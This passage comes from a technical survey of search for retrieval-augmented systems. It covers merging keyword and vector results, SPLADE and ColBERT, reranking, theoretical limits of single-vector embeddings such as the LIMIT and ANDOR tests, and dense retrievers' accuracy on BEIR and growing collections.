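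The improvement had little effect on the final answers. On Natural Questions, the system answered 41.2% of questions correctly both with DPR alone and with the merged list. On TriviaQA, it answered 57.5% correctly with DPR alone, 58.8% with BM25 alone and 59.1% with the merged list.

### Merging two ranked lists

BM25 scores and dot products are on different scales, so adding them directly can let one search drown out the other. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) avoids the problem by ignoring the scores and using only each text's position in the two lists:

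score = 1 / (k + rank in keyword list) + 1 / (k + rank in vector list)

The constant k is usually 60 and has nothing to do with the k in recall@k. A text that is missing from a list gets nothing for that list. Suppose the query is "Tarnford bridge collapse" and each search returns three of these five invented texts:

- Flood: The Tarnford bridge collapsed in 1907 after a flood.
- Talks: Talks about a new Tarnford bridge collapsed.
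- Market: Tarnford has a market on Fridays.
- Crossing: The town's crossing fell in 1907, drowning eleven people.
- Viaduct: The viaduct at Orley gave way in 1921.

| Text | Keyword rank | Vector rank | RRF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 2 | 1 | 0.0325 |
| Talks | 1 | – | 0.0164 |
| Crossing | – | 2 | 0.0161 |
| Market | 3 | – | 0.0159 |
| Viaduct | – | 3 | 0.0159 |

The right text comes first because both searches found it. The merged list also includes the crossing, which shares no word with the query. With k at 60, appearing on both lists matters far more than rank. A text ranked 60th on both lists scores higher than one ranked first on one list and missing from the other.

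RRF can also promote a wrong text. In *Balancing the Blend*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a search for "france second world war normandy" by someone who wanted military events. An American war cemetery came third in the keyword list and second in the vector list, so RRF put it first. On the 0 to 100 scale used earlier, the ranking scored 78 with vectors alone and 60 after merging.

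A weighted sum uses the scores themselves, after putting them on the same scale. A common method subtracts the lowest score in each list and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest, so that each list runs from 0 to 1. With the settings from the earlier example, BM25 gives Talks 1.09, Flood 0.98 and Market 0.27, which become 1, 0.87 and 0. Suppose the vector scores are 0.82 for Flood, 0.80 for Crossing and 0.55 for Viaduct, which become 1, 0.93 and 0. With a weight of 0.7 on vectors and 0.3 on BM25, Flood gets 0.96, Crossing 0.65 and Talks 0.30. Crossing now ranks above Talks, both because its vector score was close to the highest and because vectors have more weight.

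The best weight depends on the collection. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a system for biomedical questions that gave BM25 a weight of 0.6, chosen after tests on validation data. RRF needs no such choice, which helps explain its popularity. Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, reviewed software documentation in September 2026 and found that Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and LangChain either recommend RRF or offer only RRF. Weaviate, a vector database, had switched its default from combining ranks to combining rescaled scores after internal tests.

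### SPLADE and ColBERT

Some models match both words and meaning in a single search. SPLADE, from 2021, is a neural network that turns a text into a list of weighted words, including related words that the text doesn't contain. It might add "athletic" to a text about sports. An inverted index stores these weights in place of word counts. To score a text, the search multiplies the query's weight by the text's weight for each word they share, then adds the products. Researchers call this learned sparse retrieval, where "sparse" means that nearly all the weights are zero.

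SPLADE uses one trained network to do roughly what SIRA does by having a language model add words to documents. On FiQA's finance questions, Chauhan and Agarwal measured 35.6 for SPLADE and 23.6 for BM25. SPLADE is slower to index because its network has to process every text. On a desktop processor it handled about 10 abstracts per second, while Lucene indexed 171,000 in 11.5 seconds.

ColBERT, from 2020, is the best-known multi-vector model. It stores a vector for every token of a passage instead of one for the whole passage. To score a passage, it compares each query token with all the passage's tokens, keeps the highest dot product, and adds up these maxima:

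score(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector of the query's i-th token and pⱼ the vector of the passage's j-th token. This rule is called MaxSim. Suppose the query is "bridge collapse". In the sentence about the fallen crossing, "bridge" might match "crossing" best, at 0.7, and "collapse" might match "fell" best, at 0.8, so the sentence scores 1.5. The sentence about the stone bridge at Orley matches "bridge" perfectly, at 1.0, but its best match for "collapse" is only 0.2, so it scores 1.2. MaxSim can also give a high score to an exact match on a rare name, which a single vector for the whole passage might lose. There is a proof that several vectors can do things that one vector can't.

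Multi-vector search takes up a lot of space. For the 57,638 texts of FiQA, Wang and colleagues needed 43 MB for keyword search, 232 MB for single vectors and 4 GB for multi-vector search, even though each token vector had only 96 numbers. Multi-vector search is also slow. *LEMUR* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and Roos, 2026) speeds it up by training a small network to approximate MaxSim with one vector per document and one per query. An ordinary vector index uses these vectors to find candidates, and exact MaxSim then reorders them. This was about ten times faster than earlier methods.

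Wang and colleagues use MaxSim only to reorder the candidates that the keyword and vector searches return. This method scored higher than RRF on all 11 collections they tested, by 0.2 to 18.4 points, and it raised the score for the Normandy query from 60 to 88. Two of the researchers work for the company behind Infinity, the database that offers this feature.

### Reranking the merged list

A reranker can be more accurate still, but it has to process the query together with each candidate as the user waits. On Chauhan and Agarwal's workstation, a BM25 search took 1 to 4 milliseconds, while reranking 30 candidates took about 1.6 seconds.

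The benefit of reranking varies a great deal. In their tests, a reranker raised the score of vector search by 14.2 points on a set of COVID questions and by 4.2 on FiQA, but lowered it from 59.5 to 47.9 on the counterarguments of ArguAna. Reranking can also work badly on long documents. Wang and colleagues tested two rerankers that read at most about 512 tokens. On short forum posts, they raised the score of the merged list from 46.3 with RRF to about 51. On long Wikipedia articles, the score fell from 64.6 to 45.4 with one and 47.2 with the other, because the rerankers never saw most of the text.

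Merging also matters less when a good reranker follows it. After Chauhan and Agarwal reranked the first 30 results, the scores for a weighted sum and for vectors alone differed by at most 1.1 points on six of their seven collections.

### When merging makes the results worse

Chauhan and Agarwal's main experiment compares merging the two searches with using each alone on seven BEIR test sets. They used BM25 and BGE-small, an embedding model with 33 million parameters, and searched the vectors exactly, so index errors don't affect the results. The weighted sum gives vector search a weight of 0.7 on every test set. The last two columns show the share of queries for which the weighted sum ranked results worse or better than vector search alone.

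| Test set | BM25 | Vectors | RRF | Weighted sum | Worse (%) | Better (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 66.5 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 73.1 | 10.0 | 14.7 |
| FiQA (finance) | 23.6 | 38.5 | 36.7 | 40.9 | 14.7 | 23.1 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition) | 32.5 | 33.7 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 18.3 | 33.4 |
| ArguAna (counterarguments) | 41.4 | 59.5 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 19.1 | 21.8 |
| SciDocs (citations) | 15.8 | 19.7 | 19.5 | 20.7 | 20.9 | 26.1 |
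| TREC-COVID (medical papers) | 65.6 | 66.6 | 80.1 | 71.7 | 14.0 | 72.0 |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 78.9 | 88.8 | 86.9 | 90.0 | 8.2 | 12.4 |

The weighted sum beat both searches on every set, though it usually beat vectors by only a point or two. RRF did worse than vectors alone on five of the seven. It won clearly on TREC-COVID, where BM25 and vectors were about equally good, but that set has only 50 queries. RRF weights both searches equally, which lowers accuracy when one of them is much weaker.

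These results partly support the idea that the two methods miss different texts. Only vector search placed a relevant text in the first ten results for up to 22.5% of the queries in a set, while only BM25 did so for at most 6.7%. When only BM25 succeeded, the weighted sum ranked the relevant texts lower than BM25 did 87% to 95% of the time. The weighted sum's recall in the first ten results was still at least as high as that of vectors alone on every set, so most of the harm was to the order of the results. A language model that reads all ten passages may be unaffected by their order, but Chauhan and Agarwal didn't test generated answers.

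Adding keyword search helps a better encoder less, and can lower its score. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B in place of BGE-small, the weighted sum lowered the ArguAna score from 67.4 to 63.8. Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, saw the same pattern on BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the right text takes some reasoning. Adding BM25, which scored 14.5 alone, with equal weight raised a larger BGE model from 13.7 to 17.2, but lowered ReasonIR, an encoder trained for such queries, from 24.1 to 21.2. They advise against merging for the strongest encoders, but didn't try a weighted sum that favoured vectors, which might have avoided the loss.

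RRF can score lower than the better of the two searches, whether that is keyword or vector search. On short queries about debate topics, Wang and colleagues got 65.0 from keyword search, 39.0 from vectors and 60.4 from RRF. On Chinese news questions, they got 22.2 from keyword search, 54.3 from vectors and 44.0 from RRF. They merged only the first ten results of each search, but found that longer lists didn't solve the problem.

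Chauhan and Agarwal trained a program to predict when merging the two sets of results would help, using 17 features of the query and its results, such as the gap between the first two scores. On collections it hadn't trained on, it never did better than always merging. They recommend comparing the methods on 200 to 400 typical queries from one's own collection and choosing one setting for all queries.

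### Embeddings inside web search engines

Web search engines were built to match words and have added embeddings over the past decade. Claims Journal's *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* (2015) describes RankBrain, which turned language into vectors to guess the meaning of unfamiliar words. This helped with the 15% of daily queries that Google had never seen. Google later added neural matching, which can return pages about the "soap opera effect" for the query "why does my TV look strange". Neural matching affected about 30% of queries in 2018, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s neural matching versus RankBrain*.

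In the antitrust case *United States v. Google*, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes Google's RankEmbed and its successor, RankEmbedBERT, as ranking models trained on search logs and scores from human raters. RankEmbed can find the best documents "even if a query lacks certain terms", and a trial exhibit says that "Embedding based retrieval is effective at semantic matching of docs and queries". A Google vice president testified that RankEmbedBERT was especially useful for rare queries.

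The judge also notes that such models are only a small part of Google's search technology. The judge says little about word matching in the passages on RankEmbed, but mentions that Google identifies the "salient terms" of each query.

An agent that types keywords into a web search engine is therefore probably using embeddings as well. Komeili and colleagues, who found that Bing did slightly better than Faiss, were probably comparing a vector index with a hybrid of keyword and vector search. Three years before their comparison, Bing's *Towards More Intelligent Search Deep Learning for Query Semantics* (2018) had already described keyword matching as the traditional approach and presented deep learning as a way to find pages by the meaning of a query.

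## How much one vector can express

Dense retrieval has to fit everything about a query into one vector, whether the query is a five-word question or a page of an agent's reasoning. Karpukhin and colleagues suspected that DPR's 768-number vectors were too small to capture rare phrases such as "Thoros of Myr". If they were right, better training wouldn't help, and developers would need longer vectors or several vectors per text. Better training could be enough if the vectors are large enough but the encoders use them badly. Researchers have argued about which explanation is right since 2025, using theorems and a test that BM25 passes easily and embedding models fail.

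In an early estimate from 2020, Luan and colleagues calculated how far a random method could shrink the long word vectors of keyword search without changing which of two texts ranks higher. For a score that counts shared words, the vector size that guarantees this grows in proportion to the number of different words in the longest text. With three-word queries, texts of up to 100 different words and a 5% chance of error for each pair of texts, the size is about 31,600 numbers. A trained encoder may need far fewer because it can learn which distinctions matter, so the estimate is not a minimum for real models.

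### Counting the possible results

Suppose a collection has three texts and a search returns the two closest to the query. If each text's vector has only one number, the texts lie on a line, for example with A at 1, B at 2 and C at 3. The search can return A and B, or B and C, but never A and C. With two numbers per vector, the texts can form an equilateral triangle, and a query halfway between any two of them returns that pair.

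Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers a vector needs (its dimension) before every set of k texts can be the result of some query. They require a score gap, meaning that the lowest-scoring text in the set must beat the highest-scoring text outside it by a fixed amount. If all vectors have length 1, as in most current models, the dimension d must satisfy

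d ≥ ln(number of possible sets) / ln(1 + 2 / gap)

The proof works by counting query vectors. For any two different sets of k texts, one text belongs only to the first set and another only to the second, so the queries for the two sets must rank these two texts in opposite orders, each time by at least the gap. A short calculation shows that the two query vectors are then at least as far apart as the gap. Balls drawn around the query vectors with a radius of half the gap therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one large ball whose radius is 1 plus half the gap. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most (1 + 2 / gap)^d small ones.

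With a gap of 0.2, vectors of d numbers have room for at most 11^d queries. There are about 2.8 × 10⁵³ ways to choose 10 texts from a million, and each set of 10 needs its own query. Since 11⁵¹ is only about 1.3 × 10⁵³, the vectors need at least 52 numbers. For a billion texts, the minimum is 81.

Embedding models usually have between several hundred and 4,096 numbers per vector, far more than the 52 the theorem requires. Weller and colleagues expect the real requirement to be several times higher than 52, because an encoder must also learn from examples and handle ordinary language. But the theorem also sets a strict standard. It covers every possible set of ten texts, even a flood report with nine unrelated recipes, and it counts a search that finds nine of the ten right texts as a failure.

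Weller and colleagues reply that queries increasingly combine unrelated things. QUEST, a test set with 325,000 documents, includes the query "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels". Its 3,357 queries cover a tiny fraction of the 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20 documents, so a model could do well on QUEST and still fail on many queries of the same type.

### Why the gap matters

The first version of the theorem had no gap and used a measure called sign-rank. Sign-rank is defined for a table with a row for each query and a column for each text, with a plus where the text is relevant and a minus where it isn't. It is the smallest dimension in which query and text vectors can have dot products with exactly these signs. Weller and colleagues showed that a search needs either that many dimensions or one fewer.

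But mathematicians had already shown in 1985 that if no query has more than k relevant texts, the sign-rank is at most 2k + 1, however many texts there are. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, proved a similar result with a geometric argument and extended it to cosine scores and distances. They concluded that what encoders can learn, rather than the geometry of vectors, limits dense retrieval.

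When k = 1, vectors of three numbers are enough for every text to rank first for some query. The first text can have the vector (1, 1, 1), the second (1, 2, 4), the third (1, 3, 9), and so on, where the last two numbers are the text's position and its square. The query (−8.75, 6, −1) then gives the third text a score of 0.25, the second and fourth −0.75, and all others lower scores. Similar queries exist for the other texts. For larger k, the vectors also contain higher powers of the position.

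This works only with unlimited precision. Near the millionth text, the vectors and their queries have lengths of about 10¹². Scaling them to length 1 shrinks the gap between neighbouring texts' scores to about 10⁻²⁴, but a four-byte number keeps only about seven digits. Wang and colleagues mention this limit, and *What Limits Does Quantization Place on Dense Top-k Retrieval?* examines how restricted precision changes the result. Weller and colleagues made the gap between scores part of the theorem in their revised version.

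A larger gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant texts makes a ranking less likely to change when vectors are rounded or compressed, or when the wording changes slightly. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) asked how large this gap can be and how many dimensions it requires. If every set of k texts must have a query that ranks those texts first, the largest possible gap in a big collection is about 1/√k, even with unlimited dimensions. This is about 0.32 for sets of 10 and 0.1 for sets of 100.

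No vectors can reach a gap of 0.2 for sets larger than 25, however many dimensions they have, which makes the theorem's highest figures less worrying. For a million texts and a gap of 0.2, the formula gives at least 425 dimensions for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000, which is more than many models have. With a gap of 0.1, the minimum for sets of 100 is 335.

Bangachev and colleagues proved that vectors with about k × ln(n / k) dimensions, where n is the number of texts, can nearly reach the largest possible gap, and that vectors with substantially fewer dimensions can't. The logarithm comes from random projection, which can shrink N vectors to about ln N dimensions while nearly keeping their lengths. A suitable query vector exists if certain weighted averages of the text vectors aren't too short. Each of these is close to a plain average of a number of text vectors proportional to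 k, so the number of averages to check is roughly n raised to a multiple of k. Random projection can nearly keep the lengths of that many averages in a dimension proportional to k × ln n.

For k = 10, k × ln(n / k) is 115 for a million texts and 184 for a billion. The required vector length is some multiple of these figures, but the theorem doesn't give the multiple, so we can't say whether 768 numbers are enough. It does show that a collection can grow a thousandfold without needing much longer vectors. Bangachev and colleagues offer this as an explanation of how DPR could search 21 million passages with only 768 numbers per passage.

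### Fitting vectors without an encoder

Weller and colleagues also measured the limit by experiment. Instead of using an encoder, they let training adjust the vector of each text and query directly. Each pair of texts was the right answer to one query, and they kept adding texts until training could no longer get every pair right. For 100 texts, the vectors needed more than 18 numbers, although the theorem requires only 4. A curve fitted to the results suggests that vectors of 1,024 numbers could handle about 4 million texts, and vectors of 4,096 numbers about 250 million.

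Part of this limit came from the training method. Weller and colleagues used the same kind of loss as DPR, which divides a fixed total among all the texts. Their version adds the shares of the two relevant texts, so the loss can be small even if one of them ranks below a wrong text. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-text pair separately and pushes its score above a threshold if the text is relevant and below it if not. Their vectors needed close to five numbers, the theoretical minimum for retrieving any pair of texts, almost regardless of how many texts there were.

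Wang and colleagues trained only the text vectors and used the average of the two relevant texts' vectors as the query. Their method gives training less freedom than Weller and colleagues' method, yet it needed fewer numbers per vector. Extrapolated to a million texts, far beyond the sizes tested, the fitted curves give about 56 numbers per vector for Wang and colleagues' method and about 640 for Weller and colleagues'. A method with less freedom can't have a higher limit, so Weller and colleagues' experiment must not have reached the vectors' limit.

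### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues then built LIMIT, a test for real models. It has 50,000 short texts, each listing 48 things an invented person likes. A shortened example is "Jon Durben likes Quokkas and Apples". The 1,000 queries ask who likes a particular thing, and each has exactly two right answers. All the right answers come from the same 46 people, who can form 1,035 different pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

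Answers overlap much more in LIMIT than in other test sets. In Natural Questions, no two test questions share a relevant passage. In LIMIT, each query shares one of its two answers with about 85 other queries. The embedding models can't treat the 46 people as a few fixed groups, because almost every pair is the answer to some query.

Even the best embedding models, with up to 4,096 numbers per vector, struggled to reach a recall@100 of 20%. BM25 was close to perfect, and a multi-vector model scored in between. On a small version with only the 46 people, the best embedding model's recall@2 was still below 60%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every query correctly when given all 46 texts and all 1,000 queries in a single prompt.

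The test suits BM25 because the word in the query appears in the right texts and the items rarely share words. In another version of the small test, Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the texts with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25 lost about 89% of its score and Qwen3-Embedding about 39%, so BM25 scored below most of the embedding models. However, BM25 searched with the original query, and a language model writing the query might have added "spectacles".

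Dimension seems to be only part of what limits embedding models. The models did better with longer vectors, but freely adjusted vectors solved the 46-person version with only 12 numbers each, and Weller and colleagues accept that the models must have other weaknesses too.

A simple scheme can also solve the full test with one vector per person. LIMIT has 1,850 different items, so each vector can have one number per item, set to 1 if the person likes it and 0 otherwise. The right two people then always come first, and the vectors are shorter than Qwen3-Embedding-4B's, which have 2,560 numbers. But an ordinary encoder doesn't arrange its numbers this way, and it would be useless for other texts if it did.

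### Other explanations for the failures

S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, looked for other causes. They note that LIMIT has two relevant texts per query, so by the sign-rank result vectors of five numbers are enough. They then tested whether some of the items were confusing, since the encoders split many items into several tokens and some items, such as iced tea and black tea, resemble each other. For this test they built Atomic LIMIT, a version in which every item is a single-token noun and the items have dissimilar meanings.

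| Model | Recall@10 on LIMIT (%) | Recall@10 on Atomic LIMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (one vector) | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 39.5 | 98.2 |

Confusing items explain most of the multi-vector model's errors but few of the single-vector model's. One reason is that a single vector has to represent all 48 items in a text. Even if the items' directions were all at right angles to one another, the query's cosine with the right text would be only 1/√48, or 0.14. A multi-vector model keeps the items separate, and its score uses only the best match. S and colleagues argue that relevant texts' scores therefore stand out less in a single-vector model, which also makes it more vulnerable as a collection grows.

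Another possible cause is that encoders have never seen texts like these, since real documents are rarely lists of 48 unrelated things. Weller and colleagues tested this by training an encoder on similar examples with different items. Its recall@10 rose only from almost zero to 2.8%, so they ruled out unfamiliarity as the cause. When S and colleagues trained Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on some of LIMIT's own queries and tested it on the rest, its recall@10 reached 39.7%.

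Much of that gain probably came from memorising the answers. After training, recall@50 was 100%, which is what a model would score if it had learned to rank the 46 people who are the correct answer to any query above everyone else. Ranking those 46 first, in random order, would give a recall@10 of 22%. The same model retrieved no correct answers on Atomic LIMIT.

Training on queries that name two items worked better, raising recall@10 to 57.1% on LIMIT and 32.8% on Atomic LIMIT, so the encoder learned something more general. But this training made the encoder worse at ordinary search. Its recall@100 on MS MARCO, a set of real web search questions, fell from 63.1% to 22.8%. A multi-vector model trained on LIMIT reached 100% on that dataset and lost only about one point on MS MARCO.

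In the later version of their paper, Wang and colleagues fitted simple embedding methods to LIMIT itself, and these beat the reported scores of single-vector language models. Like the vector with one number per item, these methods show that suitable vectors exist, but they don't provide an encoder that works on new texts.

### Good query vectors that encoders don't find

The theorems concern whether good text vectors exist, but a real system has an index of vectors that an encoder has already produced. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured how well such an index could work with a perfect query encoder.

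For each test query, a ranking support vector machine used the known answers to search for a vector that ranks the relevant texts above all the others. The method subtracts the vector of each irrelevant text from that of each relevant text, then looks for a query vector whose dot product with every difference is positive. The best result it finds is a lower bound on how well the index can rank the texts.

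They tested this on 20 datasets from LIMIT, BEIR and BRIGHT, using vectors from DistilBERT (a small version of BERT) and Qwen3-Embedding-4B. On nearly all of the datasets, there were query vectors that could retrieve at least 95% of the relevant texts when the number of results was limited to the number of relevant texts. The exception was TREC-COVID, where half the queries have 529 or more relevant papers. Real query encoders rarely retrieved more than 50% of the relevant texts and often retrieved less than 25%.

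A 95% ceiling is easier to reach than it sounds, because a program given the answers and 768 or more numbers to adjust can probably find a vector that singles out almost any handful of texts, even unrelated ones. The right texts also don't have to outscore the others by a useful margin. The ceiling rules out the index as the main obstacle on these tests, but it doesn't show that any encoder could produce the right vector from the query's words.

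Wikum and colleagues also trained the encoders on 70% of the queries, or on the existing training set if there was one, and tested them on the remaining queries. The table shows the share of relevant texts the encoders retrieved, using the same measure.

| Dataset | Model | Training queries (%) | New queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHT | DistilBERT | 95.7 | 14.8 |
| BRIGHT | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 98.2 | 24.5 |
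| LIMIT | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 100 | 6.8 |
| LIMIT | GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | 100 | 99.8 |

The single-vector encoders learned their training queries almost perfectly, so their vectors could represent those answers, but the encoders failed on new queries. On LIMIT, the single-vector model's training data included all 46 relevant texts, but the model hadn't learned how a new item in a query relates to the items in a text. The multi-vector model compares tokens directly, so it could match an item that wasn't in its training data.

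Wikum and colleagues say this evidence partly reflects their training set-up, and longer training on more data might give better results. They trained each model for 3,000 steps and reported results from the final step, because they had little data left for choosing a better stopping point.

They also proved that learning a query encoder can be hard even if a good one exists. In their invented task, each text has a code of ones and zeros, and each digit of the right code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain words. Changing one word can therefore change all the results. A small network can represent the correct encoder, but any learning method that uses only averages over the training data needs exponentially more steps as the vocabulary grows. Under certain conditions, this includes training in small batches.

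The proof has little bearing on ordinary search, where changing one word in a long question usually changes the right answers only slightly. Wikum and colleagues admit that the task is contrived, and they show that another method, which solves equations using individual examples, learns it quickly.

### Queries with several conditions

The multi-vector models' success on LIMIT doesn't prove that a single vector can't do as well. According to *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026), earlier work had left open whether a single vector with as many numbers as all the token vectors together could match them. Jayaram proved that reproducing a multi-vector model's scores can require an exponentially larger single vector. But a search only needs to rank the texts in the right order. In August 2026, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues showed in *Retrieval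 Needs Multivectors* that a single vector of modest size can do this for the texts in Jayaram's example.

They then found a different example in which one vector fails at ranking too. Its queries have several conditions, each of which a text can meet in several ways. For example, a shopper might want a shirt that is red or orange and made of cotton or linen. Suppose each of these four properties has its own direction, at right angles to the others. If a single query vector is the sum of the four, a red linen shirt scores 2, but so does a polyester shirt with red and orange stripes.

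A multi-vector model can use one query vector for each condition. The colour vector is the sum of red and orange, and the fabric vector is the sum of cotton and linen, each scaled to length 1. Each shirt has one vector per property. As in ColBERT, the model adds up the best match for each query vector. The red linen shirt scores 0.71 for colour and 0.71 for fabric, a total of 1.41. The striped polyester shirt scores 0.71 for colour, because only its best colour match counts, and 0 for fabric.

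The proof covers every way of building a single vector, including the simplest, which is adding the properties together. For queries with m conditions, Agarwal and colleagues showed that a single vector needs a dimension that grows exponentially with m, while a multi-vector model needs a total size that grows only as m⁶. The proof uses queries with 4m² alternatives for each condition and texts with an enormous number of properties, about 770 million even for two conditions. It establishes that the two methods differ in principle, but we can't use it to predict when an ordinary shop's search would have problems.

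To test real models, Agarwal and colleagues built ANDOR, a set of 50,000 invented products in 20 categories with 20 properties each. Its wrong answers include products that miss only one or two conditions. Without training on the task, multi-vector models found 2 to 10 times as many of the right products as single-vector models. Training helped both, but multi-vector models still found about twice as many. The difference also remained in Jina Embeddings v4, where a single network is trained to produce both kinds of vector, so it is less likely to come from one type of model having a better network.

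Keyword search can express such a query exactly, as "(red OR orange) AND (cotton OR linen)", if the product descriptions use those words. LogicalRAG's model writes queries like this, although its test questions rarely seemed to need the operators.

### What limits dense queries in practice

For questions with a few relevant texts, the evidence suggests that the encoders limit retrieval. The stored vectors can nearly always represent the right answers, and single-vector encoders can learn the answers to their training queries almost perfectly, but they don't handle new queries as well. This weakness may last, because one vector has to combine facts that a multi-vector model or an inverted index keeps separate, and making the vector longer doesn't by itself change that.

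Longer vectors help to some extent. In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) trained 13 networks of different sizes to produce vectors of 32 to 28,672 numbers. On searches like those in the training data, a measure of error fell steadily as the vectors got longer, but by less with each increase. On legal questions and searches for scientific papers, which differ from the training data, the results were less predictable, and on some tasks longer vectors did worse. If dimension were the main limit, we would expect longer vectors to help more reliably on unfamiliar tasks.

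A real limit on what one vector can express is most likely to appear in queries with several conditions. ANDOR doesn't yet show whether the limit comes from the vectors or the training. A direct test would measure how well a single-vector encoder can fit its ANDOR training queries. If it can't fit them with any reasonable amount of training, its vectors are probably too small. If it fits them and fails only on new queries, as on LIMIT and BRIGHT, the problem is in what the encoder learns.

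The comparison should also give both sides the same storage. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps 128 numbers per token, so a 100-token text takes 12,800 numbers, more than 12 times as many as a vector from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Killingback and colleagues have shown that networks can produce single vectors that large. If such vectors still find half as many of the right products as a multi-vector model from the same network, that would be good reason to think the multi-vector model's advantage comes from keeping the vectors separate and not from storing more numbers.

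## Accuracy on unfamiliar and growing collections

Single-vector encoders already had trouble with new queries in 2021, when researchers began testing dense retrievers on subjects and kinds of question that the training data didn't cover. BM25, which needs no training, usually did as well or better. The systems in this section search once per question unless an agent is mentioned.

### BEIR and questions about names

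*BEIR* (Thakur et al., 2021) compares ten search systems on 18 test sets covering nine kinds of search, such as checking claims and spotting duplicate questions. The collections range from 3,633 to 14.9 million texts. Most of the neural systems were trained on web search questions from MS MARCO. On MS MARCO itself, the dense model TAS-B scored 40.8 and BM25 scored 22.8. Across the 18 test sets, TAS-B beat BM25 only eight times and averaged 2.8% below it. DPR, which was trained on questions about Wikipedia, averaged 47.7% below BM25.

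Dense models did worst when the subject or the task was far from their training. On biomedical questions, TAS-B scored 38.3 and BM25 scored 46.5. On finding arguments about debate topics, TAS-B scored 16.2 and BM25 scored 36.7. TAS-B also tended to rank very short texts highly. In TREC-COVID, a collection of COVID papers, half of its top results had about ten words or fewer.

Part of BM25's advantage came from the relevance labels. Nobody can judge every text for every query, so annotators judge the texts that existing search systems return, and all others count as irrelevant. If those systems match words, a relevant text that uses different words probably never gets a label. Thakur and colleagues filled in the missing judgements for the first ten results on TREC-COVID. BM25's score rose only from 65.6 to 66.8, while the dense model ANCE went from 65.4 to 73.5.

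BM25 beat DPR on simple questions about names, and the labels can't explain the difference. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 24 types of question, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", using up to 1,000 facts for each type. BM25 found a passage with the answer in its first 20 results for 72.0% of the questions, and DPR for 49.7%. For questions about birthplaces, the figures were 75.3% and 25.4%.

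DPR did well on names that many Wikipedia pages link to and much worse on rare ones. Sciavolino and colleagues trained it further on birthplace questions, choosing training names that shared no tokens with the test names. Its accuracy reached 73.9%, close to BM25's, so the encoder could handle unseen names once it had learned the type of question. Training only the passage encoder gave 72.8%, compared with 45.4% for training only the question encoder. Before this training, the passages that answer birthplace questions had vectors so close together that no question vector could easily separate them.

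The birthplace training also lowered DPR's result on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%, and raised its average over all 24 question types only to 56.2%. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (November 2026) still lists rare names among the weaknesses of dense retrievers, though it also cites work in which outside knowledge about the names helped.

### Current models on the same tests

Embedding models have since overtaken BM25 on BEIR by a wide margin. Velev (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, tested 33 systems with their published settings. The table gives average scores on BEIR's 14 public sets and shows how often a relevant text appeared in the first five results on LoTTE, a set of online forum questions on less common subjects.

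| System | BEIR average | LoTTE, relevant text in first 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| BM25 | 42.7 | 47.7 |
| TAS-B | 42.7 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 52.9 | 68.9 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 56.0 | 77.4 |
| GTE-large v1.5 | 58.7 | 79.4 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 61.2 | 87.6 |

These sets may no longer be unfamiliar to the models. Several BEIR sets come with training queries, which developers of newer encoders are free to use, and the texts have been public for years. BM25 also ran on the original queries at default settings, without help from a language model. Still, the newer encoders' lead of 10 to 18 points on BEIR is too large to dismiss, and the 2021 claim that BM25 holds up better on new subjects is out of date for public text.

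Results on specialised collections are mixed. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) used 50 questions about the operation of a scientific facility. It measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the first relevant text always ranks first and 50 if it always ranks second. BM25 scored 82.1, the embedding model BGE-M3 scored 79.2, and a hybrid of the two scored 85.1. Vectors helped more on Canadian court decisions. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), merging BM25 with Qwen embeddings raised mean reciprocal rank on long passages from 25.6 to 51.6.

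### A company collection that grows 450-fold

The strongest recent evidence for BM25 comes from *BM25 Wins at Scale*, in which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked the same 500 questions of a collection as it grew from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. The documents come from EnterpriseRAG-Bench, a set of chat messages, emails, tickets, wiki pages and call transcripts that a language model wrote for an invented AI company.

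The smallest collection holds the 722 documents needed to answer the questions, 425 distractors and two overview pages. Five documents appear in more than one category. Of the distractors, 326 are traps, which concern the right subject but give a wrong version, date or decision. The other 99 are lures for questions that the collection can't answer. Each of the 27 larger collections contains the one before it plus about 25% more documents, so the answers and distractors stay the same while the number of background documents grows.

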